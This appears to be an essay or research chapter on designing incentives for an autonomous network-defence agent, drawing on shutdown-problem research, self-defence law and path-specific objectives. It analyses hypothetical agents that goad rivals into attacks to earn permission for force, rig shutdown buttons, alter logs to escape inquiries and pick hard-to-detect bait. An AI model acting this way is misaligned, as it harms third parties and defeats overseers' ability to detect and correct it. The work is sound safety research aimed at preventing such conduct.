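$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a_1]$$

The first part compensates the agent for what it would have achieved without the interruption, which removes its reason to prevent the interruption. The second part subtracts what the agent expects to get from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a shutdown. The term can differ between actions, but for the defence agent it is −6 in both cases: 0 − 6 after keeping quiet and −0.5 − 5.5 after goading. A fixed penalty of 6 therefore works for both.

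With this term in place, the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues add in a footnote that nearly equal utilities may be enough as long as manipulation loses the agent a lot of utility. In the defence example, any charge of at least 5 stops the agent from goading, because goading directly reduces its utility by 0.5. If that reduction were only 0.05, the charge would have to be at least 5.9.

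Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, take the opposite approach and propose agents that want to be shut down. If such an agent worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. They consider the objection that it would manipulate people into shutting it down, but argue that this problem is not so serious. Even if that reply works for shutdown, it doesn't apply to a defence agent, because the attacks such an agent would provoke are the harm its designer wants to avoid.

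### Objections to indifference

Soares and colleagues also prove that, until their agent learns whether the programmers have pressed the button, it behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that is sure they never will. This explains why the indifferent defence agent takes the unrelated benefit of 1. It acts as if no attack were coming, no matter how likely its own actions make one.

An agent that acts on this assumption will not prepare for the event. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The agent will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because the correction term makes up for whatever goes wrong if there is a shutdown.

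For a network defender, this flaw is worse than the carelessness. Suppose making backups lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 and reduces the damage to the company from any attack by 2. An attack answered with force is then worth 8 to the agent before any charge, so a correction term that keeps the agent indifferent has to rise from 6 to 8. The agent then gets −0.1 with backups and 0 without them, so it makes none. If the designer leaves the charge at 6, the agent makes backups, but an attack is now worth 2 to it. It therefore goads, because goading yields 0.6 × 2 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6 and keeping quiet yields only 0.1. The agent that is charged 8 for its use of force makes backups and keeps quiet, because backups raise its expected utility from −0.2 to −0.1 and an attack is still no better for it than peace.

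The correction term can also create a new reason to bring the event about. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. Suppose it instead builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, so that the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Its expected utility given no press is now 10, and the correction term grants it the same amount when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm. A defence agent with this kind of correction could likewise arrange to provoke the rival after every bad quarter. *All the indifference designs*, a later survey of such methods, traces the problem to conditional probabilities, which the agent can manipulate even when it has nothing to gain from the event itself.

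Soares and colleagues suspected that counterfactual reasoning could fix the coin problem, and later work pursued this idea. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) replaces an event that the agent can influence with a version that it cannot, for instance what would have happened under a fixed default policy.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) represents the shutdown problem as a causal influence diagram, which makes it possible to compare the proposals. The main path runs from the agent's first decision to the human's instruction, then to the agent's second decision, to whether the system shuts down, and to the human's utility. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) calls such diagrams *shutdown games*. The defence agent's permission path has a similar shape, with the attack in place of the instruction.

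Carey and Everitt identify three conditions which together guarantee that the human does not come out worse off in expectation:

- **Obedience:** the system shuts down whenever the human tells it to.
- **Vigilance:** the human gives the instruction whenever continuing would be worse for them than shutdown.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down would not leave the human with negative expected utility, so the agent cannot protect itself by becoming indispensable.

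They prove that utility indifference guarantees a weak form of this result only under strong assumptions. One is that the agent can still obey later, whatever it did first. An agent that sees no point in preparing for shutdown may well violate this assumption. *Causal indifference*, which Carey and Everitt credit to Taylor, relaxes it. The agent plans for a world with the shutdown instruction and a world without it, and disregards its own influence on which comes about, so it has a reason to prepare for both but no reason to steer towards either. This method changes how the training objective treats the agent's influence instead of adjusting a payoff. But Carey and Everitt still have to assume that the human stays vigilant when the agent is indifferent, and they conclude that no earlier proposal gives the full guarantee without strong assumptions. In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still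 described an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

A defence agent doesn't need to meet as strict a standard as indifference. Soares and colleagues wanted indifference because a shutdown button is useless if the agent tries to cause or prevent shutdown. Even for shutdown, Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the requirement that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, since it might be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

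Thorstad also argues that neutrality can make an agent perform much worse. He discusses agents trained to be neutral about how long they keep running, a different method from utility indifference. In his example, a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button, and the longer game lets it collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral one randomises between the two lengths and so collects fewer coins on average. This loss grows without limit as the designer adds coins to the longer game.

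The asymmetry is clearer with attacks on a network. The company wants its agent to avoid attacks, and making the agent indifferent to them would remove that preference. The designer only needs to ensure that an attack is never better for the agent than no attack, which the charge on force does if it is the right size.

### Gains that escape the charge

To set the charge, the designer has to know how much the agent gains from force. Let $m$ be the part of this gain that the charge doesn't cover. It replaces $g$ in the earlier calculation, so the agent does better by goading when $m$ is above 3. A designer who noticed only half of the gain of 8 would charge 4, leaving $m$ = 4. The agent would then get 0.7 from goading and 0.2 from keeping quiet, so it would goad.

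The margin of 3 comes from the damage that force fails to prevent and from what the agent loses by goading. It shrinks when provocative conduct is useful for other reasons. With the unrelated benefit of 1, the agent goads if the missed gain is more than 1. The indifferent agent has a smaller margin. Without the benefit, it goads if its charge is more than 1 too low, and with the benefit, it goads even when the charge is exactly right.

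Seized cryptocurrency has a market price, but other gains are harder to measure. To value the customers who leave a weakened competitor, the designer has to estimate how many would have left anyway. Valuing the attacks that a disabled server prevents requires an estimate of how many the rival would have launched. Which gains need a charge depends on how broad the agent's objective is. A competitor's lost customers need no charge if the objective includes only damage to the network, because they bring the agent nothing, but if it includes the company's profit, every way that the rival's misfortune raises that profit needs one.

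The company may not want an accurate measurement either. The charge exists only in the agent's objective, so nobody pays it. If the gain of 8 is real money for the company, an agent that stops goading lowers the company's expected result from 3.1 to 0.6. An outside auditor or regulator would have to set the charge, or turn it into a fine that the company pays.

Training adds another source of error, because a learning system may not respond to a charge as an ideal maximiser would. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) trained defenders in CybORG, a simulated company network that already includes a charge of this type. The defender loses 1 point of reward for restoring a computer to its original state, because this interrupts people's work, and 10 points when an attacker disrupts the most important server. They found that learning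 was sensitive to both the absolute and relative size of the penalties. So a charge that is correct in theory could still produce an agent that strikes too readily or hardly defends itself.

Soares and colleagues object to penalties more generally, because an agent that stands to gain from something its designers have penalised has a reason to search for versions of it that the penalty does not cover. They compare such a design to a toaster that burns bread, where the engineer adds a refrigerating element instead of fixing the heating coil. This objection applies to the penalty on force wherever $m$ is positive, since a capable agent would look for the kinds of force whose benefits its designer had failed to account for.

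### Limiting force to what stops the attack

The agent could instead be permitted to use only force that brings it little gain. Suppose it may do no more than is needed to stop the attack, and that cutting the rival's connection to the company's network is enough. If this limits the damage to 2 and leaves the server intact, $g$ is 0. The agent then keeps quiet, as it does with the full charge, but nobody has to work out how large a charge to set. The rival also keeps its server, which no charge in the agent's objective would ensure.

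Milder force may protect the network less well. If cutting the connection left damage of 5, the agent would expect −0.5 from keeping quiet and −3.5 from goading. Each attack would then leave the company 3 worse off than if the agent had limited the damage to 2, an average loss of 0.3 given the one-in-ten chance of attack when the agent keeps quiet. But the agent would have a stronger reason not to goad, because goading would leave it 3 worse off than keeping quiet, instead of 1.5.

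The limit doesn't have to remove the whole gain. In the earlier case of a rival whose attacks cost the company 1 a month, an eight-month outage made goading worthwhile. An outage of up to three months gives a $g$ of at most 3, and then goading is no better than keeping quiet. Checking how long a server was down is also much easier than working out what the outage was worth.

If the agent decides how much force an attack requires, the problem returns, because an agent that gains from a longer outage has a reason to judge that a shorter one would not be enough. A fixed list of permitted actions avoids this, as in the NATO design that confines destructive actions to the agent's own computer. But a fixed list cannot adapt to an attack that its designer did not foresee. A designer who wants some flexibility could permit a wider range of force and penalise the agent for the gain that remains.

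### Rewards for repelled attacks

A bonus for each attack repelled raises $g$ directly, so it has the opposite effect to a limit on force. If force brings no other gain, any bonus above 3 makes the agent goad. A charge based on the company's gains from force would not account for the bonus, because the company gains nothing from it.

Designers can instead reward the condition they want to maintain. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the usual goal as keeping a system running for its users while its computers remain uncompromised, and warns that a misaligned reward lets an agent score well without defending anything. An agent rewarded for every period in which the network stays uncompromised cannot gain from an attack, because it already earns the maximum reward when no one attacks.

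Some evidence suggests that such a reward also trains good defenders. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared several reward schemes in two simulators, with 25 training runs for each configuration. In the simpler simulator, defenders lost the fewest machines on average when they gained 1 for each step with no machine compromised and lost 1 for each step with all machines compromised. Defenders that received only the reward for a clean network came second. Both did better than defenders penalised for each compromised machine, with or without extra penalties for defensive actions. The attacker in that simulator followed a fixed script and attacked in 90% of its turns whatever the defender did, so no defender could have learned to provoke it.

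In the running example, suppose force brings no gain and the agent receives 1 whenever no attack occurs. Keeping quiet then gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, and goading gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) − 0.5 = −1.3. Goading leaves the agent 2 worse off than keeping quiet, compared with 1.5 worse off without the reward for peace.

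## Withdrawing the permission from an agent that provoked the attack

A penalty on force makes every attack worth less to the agent, whether or not the agent provoked it. A designer could instead leave the gain from force unchanged and adopt a *forfeiture rule*, which withdraws the agent's defence permission only if an inquiry finds that it provoked the attack. Similarly, in criminal law, someone who picks a fight to get an excuse for violence can lose the right to plead self-defence.

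### Provoked self-defence in American law

Under section 3.04(2)(b) of the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures, deadly force is not justifiable if the person using it provoked the attack in the same encounter "with the purpose of causing death or serious bodily injury". The rule is narrow, because the provoker may still use lesser force and the clause doesn't cover someone who insults an enemy on Monday hoping to be attacked on Friday.

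Texas's penal code denies the justification, whatever the degree of force, to anyone who provoked the other person's unlawful force, unless the provoker then abandons the encounter, or makes clear that he wants to, and the other person attacks anyway. The statute doesn't mention motive, but the courts have added a motive requirement. In *Smith v. State* (1998), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals held that a jury should consider provocation only if there is enough evidence that the defendant did or said something that provoked the attack, that the act or words were reasonably calculated to provoke it, and that the defendant meant to create a pretext for harming the other person.

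Someone who sets out to provoke an enemy but then changes their mind therefore keeps the right to self-defence. So does someone whose harmless remark sets off an attack that it had no tendency to cause. Even a person whose wrongful act provokes an attack keeps the right if the act was not part of a plan to do harm. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals recalled the case of a night watchman whose duties included checking the back doors of businesses. A man inside one of them heard noises, came out armed and fired, and the watchman shot him. The watchman's rounds had caused the attack, but he had not planned it.

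Juries usually have to infer the plan from circumstances. The defendant in *Smith* kept up a loud argument with a woman in the victim's home after the victim had warned him to stop. On one version of events, the victim then attacked him, and he stabbed the victim to death. The majority thought a jury could infer a plan from this and from the defendant's earlier quarrels with the victim. Two judges dissented because no witness could say what the argument had been about, or that the defendant meant it to provoke an attack.

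A later prosecution failed on this point. *Provoking the difficulty* (Akins, 2016) describes an off-duty border agent who scuffled with the staff of a nightclub, fetched a gun from his truck and shot the owner, who had approached with a gun of his own. The same court agreed that the agent's conduct was likely to provoke an attack and might have provoked this one. But the agent did not know the owner and had not sought him out, so there was no evidence that he had staged the quarrel to get a chance to kill the owner, and he got a new trial.

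Texas courts may drop the pretext requirement. In *Israel Ballester, II v. The State of Texas* (2025), the Texas Court of Appeals reversed two assault convictions because the trial judge had refused to give the jury the *Smith* definition of provocation. SPA's *Ballester, Israel, II* (2026), a case summary from the State Prosecuting Attorney, gives the state's reply that the requirement has no basis in the statute and that most of the older cases cited for it go against it. The state's highest criminal court agreed in March 2026 to review the case, which was still pending in August.

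In the District of Columbia, people who deliberately go where their presence will provoke trouble can already forfeit self-defence, whether or not they intend to provoke violence. The court held this in *Andrews v. United States* (2015), according to a summary by the legal research site midpage. The brother of the defendant's former girlfriend had allegedly threatened the defendant with a knife. Three days later, the defendant announced that he was coming to the family's house, and the brother replied that he would be waiting. The defendant arrived armed and shot the brother dead on the porch.

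### Why a provoker should lose the right

These rules are hard to justify. A judge in Washington State imagined a white supremacist who shouts racial insults at the funeral of a Black civil rights leader. Enraged mourners rush him, and he pulls out a hidden gun and kills several of them. The mourners act wrongly, because an insult does not justify violence. Normally the victim of a wrongful attack may fight back, yet few people would grant him that right.

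Ferzan (2013), in *Provocateurs*, argues that a person who provokes an attack forfeits the right to defend against it because they started the fight. People who threaten others lose their protection against defensive force, so their victims may strike them. Provokers pose no such threat, so striking them is still wrong. They lose only the right to defend themselves, and only if they knew they were risking an attack and had no justification or excuse for doing so. Ferzan compares this forfeiture to giving away property or letting someone use it, which also changes what two people may do to each other.

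Paul Robinson, whose 1985 article Ferzan criticises, would keep the defence and punish the earlier act that made it necessary. His method works well when someone carelessly starts a fire. That person ought to burn a strip of a neighbour's field if doing so will stop the fire from spreading, and should then be punished for the carelessness rather than for deliberately burning the field. Under this method, the killings at the funeral are justified, but the white supremacist is still punished for them because of what he did and planned beforehand. Ferzan thinks it more natural to say that he was not allowed to kill the mourners.

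Larry Alexander thinks the problem needs no special doctrine. On his view, the provoker is fully guilty as soon as he provokes the attack, but he keeps his right to self-defence. In *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense* (2013), Alexander discusses a related case in which a "culpable faker" points an unloaded gun at someone and threatens to kill him. The frightened victim prepares to shoot, and the faker has no way to reveal the bluff. Alexander would punish the faker severely for the bluff if he knew it could lead to this, but would not punish him for defending himself if he had to do so. The punishment would be the same if nobody got hurt, since Alexander does not think results affect what a wrongdoer deserves.

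Other philosophers agree that provokers lose some rights but see no need for a second kind of forfeiture. They argue that attackers and provokers both lose rights in proportion to their contribution to a wrongful threat. Under Ferzan's rule, the loss depends on how much violence the provoker foresaw. Someone who expects a murderous response to a trivial insult may not resist it at all, while someone who throws a punch may still resist a murderous response he did not foresee. On the proportional view, the white supremacist could protect his life by milder means but could not kill the mourners. The proportional view seems the better account of how much a provoker should lose, but it requires dividing responsibility between two people who both chose to act, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

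Ferzan's other main example is the film *Death Wish*, in which Charles Bronson's character poses as an easy victim so that muggers will attack him and he can kill them in self-defence. He insults nobody, and people are free to walk alone at night even if they know it may attract criminals. If killing the muggers is justified when they attack, it is hard to see what is wrong with arranging the occasion. Ferzan answers that the character becomes a vigilante who takes over the state's role. Ferzan also compares the case to police entrapment, which seems unfair because it confronts people with temptations they would otherwise never have met, in order to judge them by their response. Ferzan's objection presupposes a state that works reasonably well.

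A defence agent can provoke an attack by mocking a rival in public, which resembles the funeral, or by leaving a poorly protected machine where the rival will find it, which resembles *Death Wish*. A forfeiture rule is harder to apply to bait, because network defenders routinely set out decoy machines, called honeypots, to study intruders. The rule has to distinguish these from decoys meant to make a counterattack permissible.

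### The forfeiture rule in numbers

The diagram needs one more chance node, the *finding*, which is the verdict of an inquiry into whether the agent provoked the attack. The agent's conduct influences the finding. The attack does too, because an inquiry is held only if an attack has happened. The last addition is an arrow from the finding to permission.

Let $q$ be the probability that the inquiry catches an agent that goaded its rival. Suppose for now that it never blames a quiet agent and that the verdict arrives before the agent has to respond. With $g$ = 8, an attack is worth 6 to an agent that may use force and −10 to one that may not, so a finding takes away 16. The expected utility of goading becomes

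$$0.6 \times (6 - 16q) - 0.5 = 3.1 - 9.6q$$

The agent still gets 0.6 by keeping quiet, so the rule deters it from provoking an attack if $q$ is above 2.5/9.6, or about 0.26. Catching just over a quarter of provocations is enough because the sanction is so heavy.

A larger gain from force requires better detection to deter goading, up to $q$ = 5/6. At $q$ = 0.5, the rule deters goading for any $g$ below 19.5. If $q$ is above 5/6, no gain makes goading worthwhile, because the agent would be attacked and keep its permission with a probability below 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. Goading would then give it fewer chances to use force than keeping quiet.

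The legal definition of provocation affects $q$. Suppose an inquiry can prove each of the three parts of the Texas test 60% of the time, independently of the others. It then catches 0.6³, or about 22%, of provocations, and goading yields about 1.0, which is still more than keeping quiet yields. If the pretext requirement is removed, only two parts remain to be proved, so the inquiry catches 0.6², or 36%. Goading then yields about −0.4, and the agent keeps quiet.

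Dropping the requirement also deters careless provocation. The careless agent described earlier, with $g$ = 0 and an unrelated benefit of 2, has an expected utility of 0.8 from its provocative conduct and −0.2 from keeping quiet. It does not want to be attacked, so it would keep its permission under the Texas test but could lose it under the District of Columbia's rule. A finding would lower its utility after an attack by 8, making its expected utility from the conduct 0.8 − 4.8$q$. It would therefore keep quiet at any $q$ above about 0.21.

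But a broader rule also covers conduct the company has every right to engage in, such as publishing an honest analysis of a criminal group's methods. Ferzan's condition that the risk be unjustified would exclude such conduct, though the inquiry would then have the harder task of deciding whether the risk was justified.

If the inquiry has probability $r$ of wrongly blaming a quiet agent after an attack, keeping quiet is worth 0.6 − 1.6$r$. The innocent agent loses 1.6$r$, and its network goes undefended after each false finding. False findings also weaken deterrence by making good conduct less rewarding, so the detection probability must exceed 0.26 + $r$/6. Withdrawing the permission after more than about 31% of attacks, regardless of the agent's conduct, would also deter goading, but only by making the permission less valuable. A rival that can fabricate evidence of provocation can make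 these problems worse by deliberately raising $r$.

The Texas exception for people who abandon the encounter would be risky to copy. Suppose the agent goads its rival and then apologises, and the apology lowers the probability of an attack only from 0.6 to 0.5 but is certain to restore the permission. The agent then expects 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 = 2.5, far more than it expects from keeping quiet. Many jurisdictions have ruled this out. Under the Kansas statute that Ferzan cites as typical, people who provoke an attack as an excuse to injure the attacker cannot regain the defence by withdrawing, although other provokers can.

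### Hiding the provocation

A new causal path runs from the agent's conduct through the finding and the permission to the use of force, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the finding. At $q$ = 0.5, the agent keeps quiet and has an expected utility of 0.6. If it could decide the finding, it would goad and clear itself every time, for an expected utility of 3.1. It would therefore gain 2.5 from controlling the finding.

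Partial control over $q$ is also valuable to the agent. If it could cut $q$ from 0.5 to 0.1, for example by altering its logs, goading would yield 3.1 − 0.96 = 2.14. The agent would do this whenever doing so reduced its utility by less than 1.54. A rule meant to stop goading would then fail to stop it and also give the agent a reason to conceal it.

The agent could also choose a provocation that is hard to recognise. If public mockery raises the probability of an attack to 0.6 but the inquiry catches it nine times in ten, mockery yields −5.54. A neglected machine left within the rival's reach might raise the probability only to 0.4, but if the inquiry recognises it as bait one time in ten, it yields 0.4 × (6 − 1.6) − 0.5 = 1.26, and the agent prefers it to keeping quiet. An average detection rate can therefore be misleading, because the rule has to catch the least conspicuous provocation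 that still works.

Human provokers have the same options. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals noted that a provoker may insult a third person to deflect attention from the real plan, and it counts such insults as provocation if they were calculated to draw the attack and did draw it.

An innocent agent also has an incentive to influence the finding. If false findings occur with probability 0.1, eliminating them is worth 0.16 to a quiet agent, which might arrange for tamper-proof logs to prove its innocence. Trying to influence the inquiry therefore does not prove guilt. The relevant test is whether the agent's efforts make the verdict more accurate. The surest protection against tampering is to keep the records on systems the agent cannot write to.

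### Punishing the provocation instead

Robinson's and Alexander's views suggest a different design. The agent keeps its permission even if the inquiry finds that it provoked the attack, but that finding subtracts a penalty $F$ from its utility. Goading is then worth 3.1 − 0.6$qF$. At $q$ = 0.5, the penalty has to exceed about 8.3 to deter goading. If the inquiry investigated provocative conduct whether or not an attack followed, as Alexander's indifference to results would suggest, a penalty above 5 would be enough.

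A penalty of 16 gives the agent the same incentive as forfeiture, because the agent also loses 16 when it may not answer an attack. The two differ in who is harmed after a finding. Forfeiture spares the rival's server but leaves the company's network undefended, which raises the damage from 2 to 10. The penalty keeps the network defended but lets the agent disable the server of a rival it has provoked. Ferzan's intuition about the funeral concerns that rival. The case for keeping the defence seems much stronger when the network belongs to a hospital, whose patients had no part in the provocation.

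The proportional view of forfeiture suggests a compromise in which the agent, after a finding, could keep the right to cut the rival's connection but lose the right to disable the server. If cutting the connection limits the damage to 2, as assumed earlier, an attack after a finding is worth −2 to the agent.

| After a finding, the agent | Goading yields | Detection needed, without false findings | Loss to a quiet agent from false findings | Damage per attack | Rival's server |
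|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loses the permission | 3.1 − 9.6$q$ | 0.26 | 1.6$r$ | 10 | Intact |
| may only cut the connection | 3.1 − 4.8$q$ | 0.52 | 0.8$r$ | 2 | Intact |
| keeps the permission, penalty of 9 | 3.1 − 5.4$q$ | 0.46 | 0.9$r$ | 2 | Disabled |
| keeps the permission, penalty of 16 | 3.1 − 9.6$q$ | 0.26 | 1.6$r$ | 2 | Disabled |
| may only cut the connection, penalty of 8 | 3.1 − 9.6$q$ | 0.26 | 1.6$r$ | 2 | Intact |

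The combination in the last row deters provocation as effectively as full forfeiture does, and it protects both the network and the server. It requires an effective mild response. If one exists, the designer could instead forbid stronger force in every case, but that would also stop an agent that had provoked nobody from using it.

None of these designs removes the incentive to hide. With a penalty of 9, an agent gains 1.96 by cutting $q$ from 0.5 to 0.1. This is more than it would gain under forfeiture, because it still gets caught sometimes and loses less each time.

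The choice may depend on timing. Criminal courts rule on self-defence long after the fight, when they can only punish force already used. An agent that has provoked an attack and faces such a court gets −10 if it does nothing and 6 minus the expected punishment if it strikes. It holds back only if the expected punishment exceeds 16, which at $q$ = 0.5 means a punishment above 32. If the punishment is milder, the agent strikes, so the forfeiture is in effect a penalty. The permission is actually withdrawn only if the verdict arrives while the attack is still under way. An automated check might be fast enough, but it would probably make more errors than a later investigation.

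Forfeiture has an advantage over a penalty that exists only in the agent's objective, because it also affects the company. Suppose the gain of 8 is real money. With real-time forfeiture at $q$ = 0.5, the company loses 1.7 on average if its agent goads and gains 0.6 if its agent stays quiet, so it has its own reason to want a quiet agent.

### Wanting an attack and intending one

The Texas test requires purpose, which is difficult to establish for software. An instrumental control incentive on the attack is not an adequate substitute for purpose, because an agent that tries to avoid attacks also has that incentive.

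*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines which outcomes an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would have found some other action just as good, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

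The formal version compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi \mid W}\big]$$

Here $U$ is total utility and $Y$ is a set of variables. On the right-hand side, the agent follows the alternative policy, but in the *settings* listed in $W$, and only in those, the variables in $Y$ take the values they would have had under $\pi$. A setting fixes every noise term, and so every chance outcome. $Y$ may contain more than one variable because agents often act for several reasons. To exclude side effects, Ward and colleagues require that no smaller choice of variables or settings would satisfy the inequality.

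To apply this to the original design, which has no finding, suppose there are three settings. With probability 0.1 the rival attacks whatever the agent does, with probability 0.5 it attacks only if goaded, and with probability 0.4 it never attacks. At $g$ = 8 the agent goads and expects 3.1. If it kept quiet but the rival attacked as though goaded, it would expect 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. Since 3.6 is at least 3.1, the agent intends the attack, but only in the setting where the rival attacks only if goaded. An attack that would have happened anyway is not part of the agent's reason for goading. This matches the Texas requirement that the defendant's conduct actually provoked the attack. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that, in an agent's own model of the world, its decision is always a cause of whatever it intentionally brings about.

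The same calculation shows that the agent intends to obtain the permission, use force and gain from the rival's loss. It doesn't intend the damage of 2 to its network, because guaranteeing that damage would not make keeping quiet more attractive.

At $g$ = 0 the agent keeps quiet, intending that the rival not attack. It also keeps quiet partly to avoid the effort of goading. Even if goading drew no extra attacks, the agent would expect −0.7 from it, compared with −0.2 from keeping quiet. The two options would be equally good only if goading also took no effort. The definition thus distinguishes two agents that the test for instrumental control treats alike. Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical criterion for intention is the same as for an instrumental control incentive, so the graph alone cannot distinguish these agents.

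The definition also distinguishes a pretext from other reasons for wanting an attack. Suppose an agent with a honeypot gains 8 from studying the rival's methods during an attack and nothing from disabling the rival's server. Its numbers are the same as before, so it goads and intends the attack. But a permission without an attack would be useless to it, so it intends neither the permission nor the use of force. It would satisfy the first two parts of the Texas test, but not the requirement of a pretext.

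Mixed motives are more difficult. Suppose the agent with $g$ = 8 also wins customers worth 1 through its provocative conduct, so that it expects 4.1 from that conduct. Keeping quiet would bring it 3.6 if the attack were guaranteed and 1.6 if the customers were, both less than 4.1. With both guaranteed, it would get 4.6. It therefore intends both the attack and the customers, even though the customers alone would have been reason enough to go ahead. In *Smith*, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals treated carrying on an argument for its own sake and doing so to lure the victim as alternatives, and did not say what a jury should do with someone who had both aims.

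The careless agent with an unrelated benefit of 2 does not intend the attacks it causes, because it would keep quiet if it had the benefit anyway. Ward and colleagues say that their definition captures what lawyers call direct intent, not indirect intent, which also covers side effects that are almost certain. An attack with probability 0.6 is not certain enough to count as indirectly intended either. Ferzan would ask whether the agent knowingly ran an unjustified risk, which requires judging whether the benefit was worth the danger to others.

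We can also infer a program's intentions from its behaviour. Under a second definition by Ward and colleagues, an agent intends an outcome if it acts differently once someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that adapts optimally to every change in its environment and changes course only when it gains by it. In one of their examples, a program was trained on a video game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the far end, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for running there.

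An inquiry could run the same kind of test on a copy of the defence agent in a simulator. In the setting where goading matters, it would make the rival attack even if the agent kept quiet. An agent that goads only to cause the attack would stop, because it could avoid the 0.5 penalty. The careless agent and the agent with mixed motives would both continue. To tell those two apart, the inquiry would guarantee the unrelated benefit instead of the attack. The careless agent would then keep quiet, while the agent with mixed motives would still goad. If goading carried no penalty, an agent that goads only to cause the attack would be indifferent once the attack was guaranteed, and the test might miss it.

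Such tests can also wrongly attribute intent to an agent. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive but refused once the user claimed to know the method already. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. More likely, the user's remark made the request look more dangerous. A defence agent might likewise stop goading in the simulator because the staged attack looks suspicious. Investigators who mistook this for a sign of intent would withdraw the permission from an agent that had never intended the attack.

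## Training the agent to ignore the permission its conduct would earn

A forfeiture rule depends on investigators being able to establish who provoked an attack, and it gives the agent a reason to mislead them. A designer can avoid both problems by training the agent to decide whether to goad a rival without giving any weight to the permission to use force that goading would bring. The agent still keeps that permission and uses force if the rival attacks.

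*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a general method for training agents in this way. A path-specific objective scores each action only by the effects it has along chosen causal paths. The action still has its other effects, but they don't count towards the agent's score.

### Delicate variables and imputed values

The method first divides the environment into two parts. Farquhar and colleagues call a part *delicate* if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. A suitable reward may be hard to write because nobody can rank the possible outcomes, or because designers do not trust themselves to describe the ranking. The agent may be able to tamper with whatever enforces the reward, or the law may forbid the influence, as it forbids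 manipulating a share price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

Attacks on a company's network don't fit this description well, since the company wants fewer of them. Permission to defend fits better, because the designer wants the agent to act on the permission without trying to get it.

Once the designer has chosen the delicate variables, $\mathbf{Z}$, the objective for a single decision takes four steps:

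1. Choose a default action $\bar a$, against which to compare the others.
2. Assume a policy $\pi$ for all later decisions, which turns them into chance nodes.
3. Work out the values $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ that the delicate variables would take if the agent chose the default action. These are the *imputed values*.
4. Score each possible action $a$ by the utility it would bring if it had all its usual effects, except that the delicate variables kept their imputed values.

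In symbols, the score for a given setting $\epsilon$ of the noise terms is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon)$$

Strictly speaking, the objective is this score minus the utility of the default action. That utility is the same whichever action the agent considers, so leaving it out does not change the agent's choice.

The proof that this removes the incentive begins with the original diagram, where the action can influence the delicate variables directly or through the rest of the environment. Deleting both kinds of arrow leaves no directed path from the action to any delicate variable, so by the graphical criterion of Everitt and colleagues, the cut graph has no instrumental control incentive on those variables. Because the trained agent acts in the uncut world, the proof must also show that this result applies to it. It uses a definition from Judea Pearl, under which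 the effect of an action along chosen paths equals its total effect in a modified model, where every variable that depends on the delicate ones receives their imputed values. An agent that maximises the path-specific objective in the real world therefore chooses exactly as an ordinary maximiser would in the modified model, so its incentives are those of the cut graph.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to find the imputed values. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trustworthy default policy. If that is too difficult, designers can assume a rule for how the delicate variables usually develop, or hold them at their present values. The imputed values must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, otherwise the incentive returns. Several earlier proposals are special cases of this approach. For example, the repaired recommender predicts clicks from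 a frozen model of the user's preferences, which holds the delicate variable at a fixed value.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes so long that the agent gets a reward of only 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing there, blocking the way. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the short way.

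An ordinary agent pushes the person out of the way and takes the short route for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent's training objective treats the person's position as delicate and holds it at its present value. While the person is on the path, the short route is worth 0 to this agent even after a push, so it takes the long route for a reward of 1. If the person falls into the river by accident, the present value changes, and the agent takes the short route for 10.

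The experiment also tested a clumsier agent, which had a one in ten chance of acting at random at each step and so sometimes pushed the person in by mistake. When that happened, it went on to use the short way. Its average reward was 1.43. To measure what the designers cared about, Farquhar and colleagues also computed a return that included a penalty of 11 for barging. On that measure the ordinary agent got −1, the clumsy agent 0.9 and the path-specific agent that made no mistakes 1. They concede that a penalty would have been enough in such a simple world, and intend their method for cases in which nobody knows how to write one.

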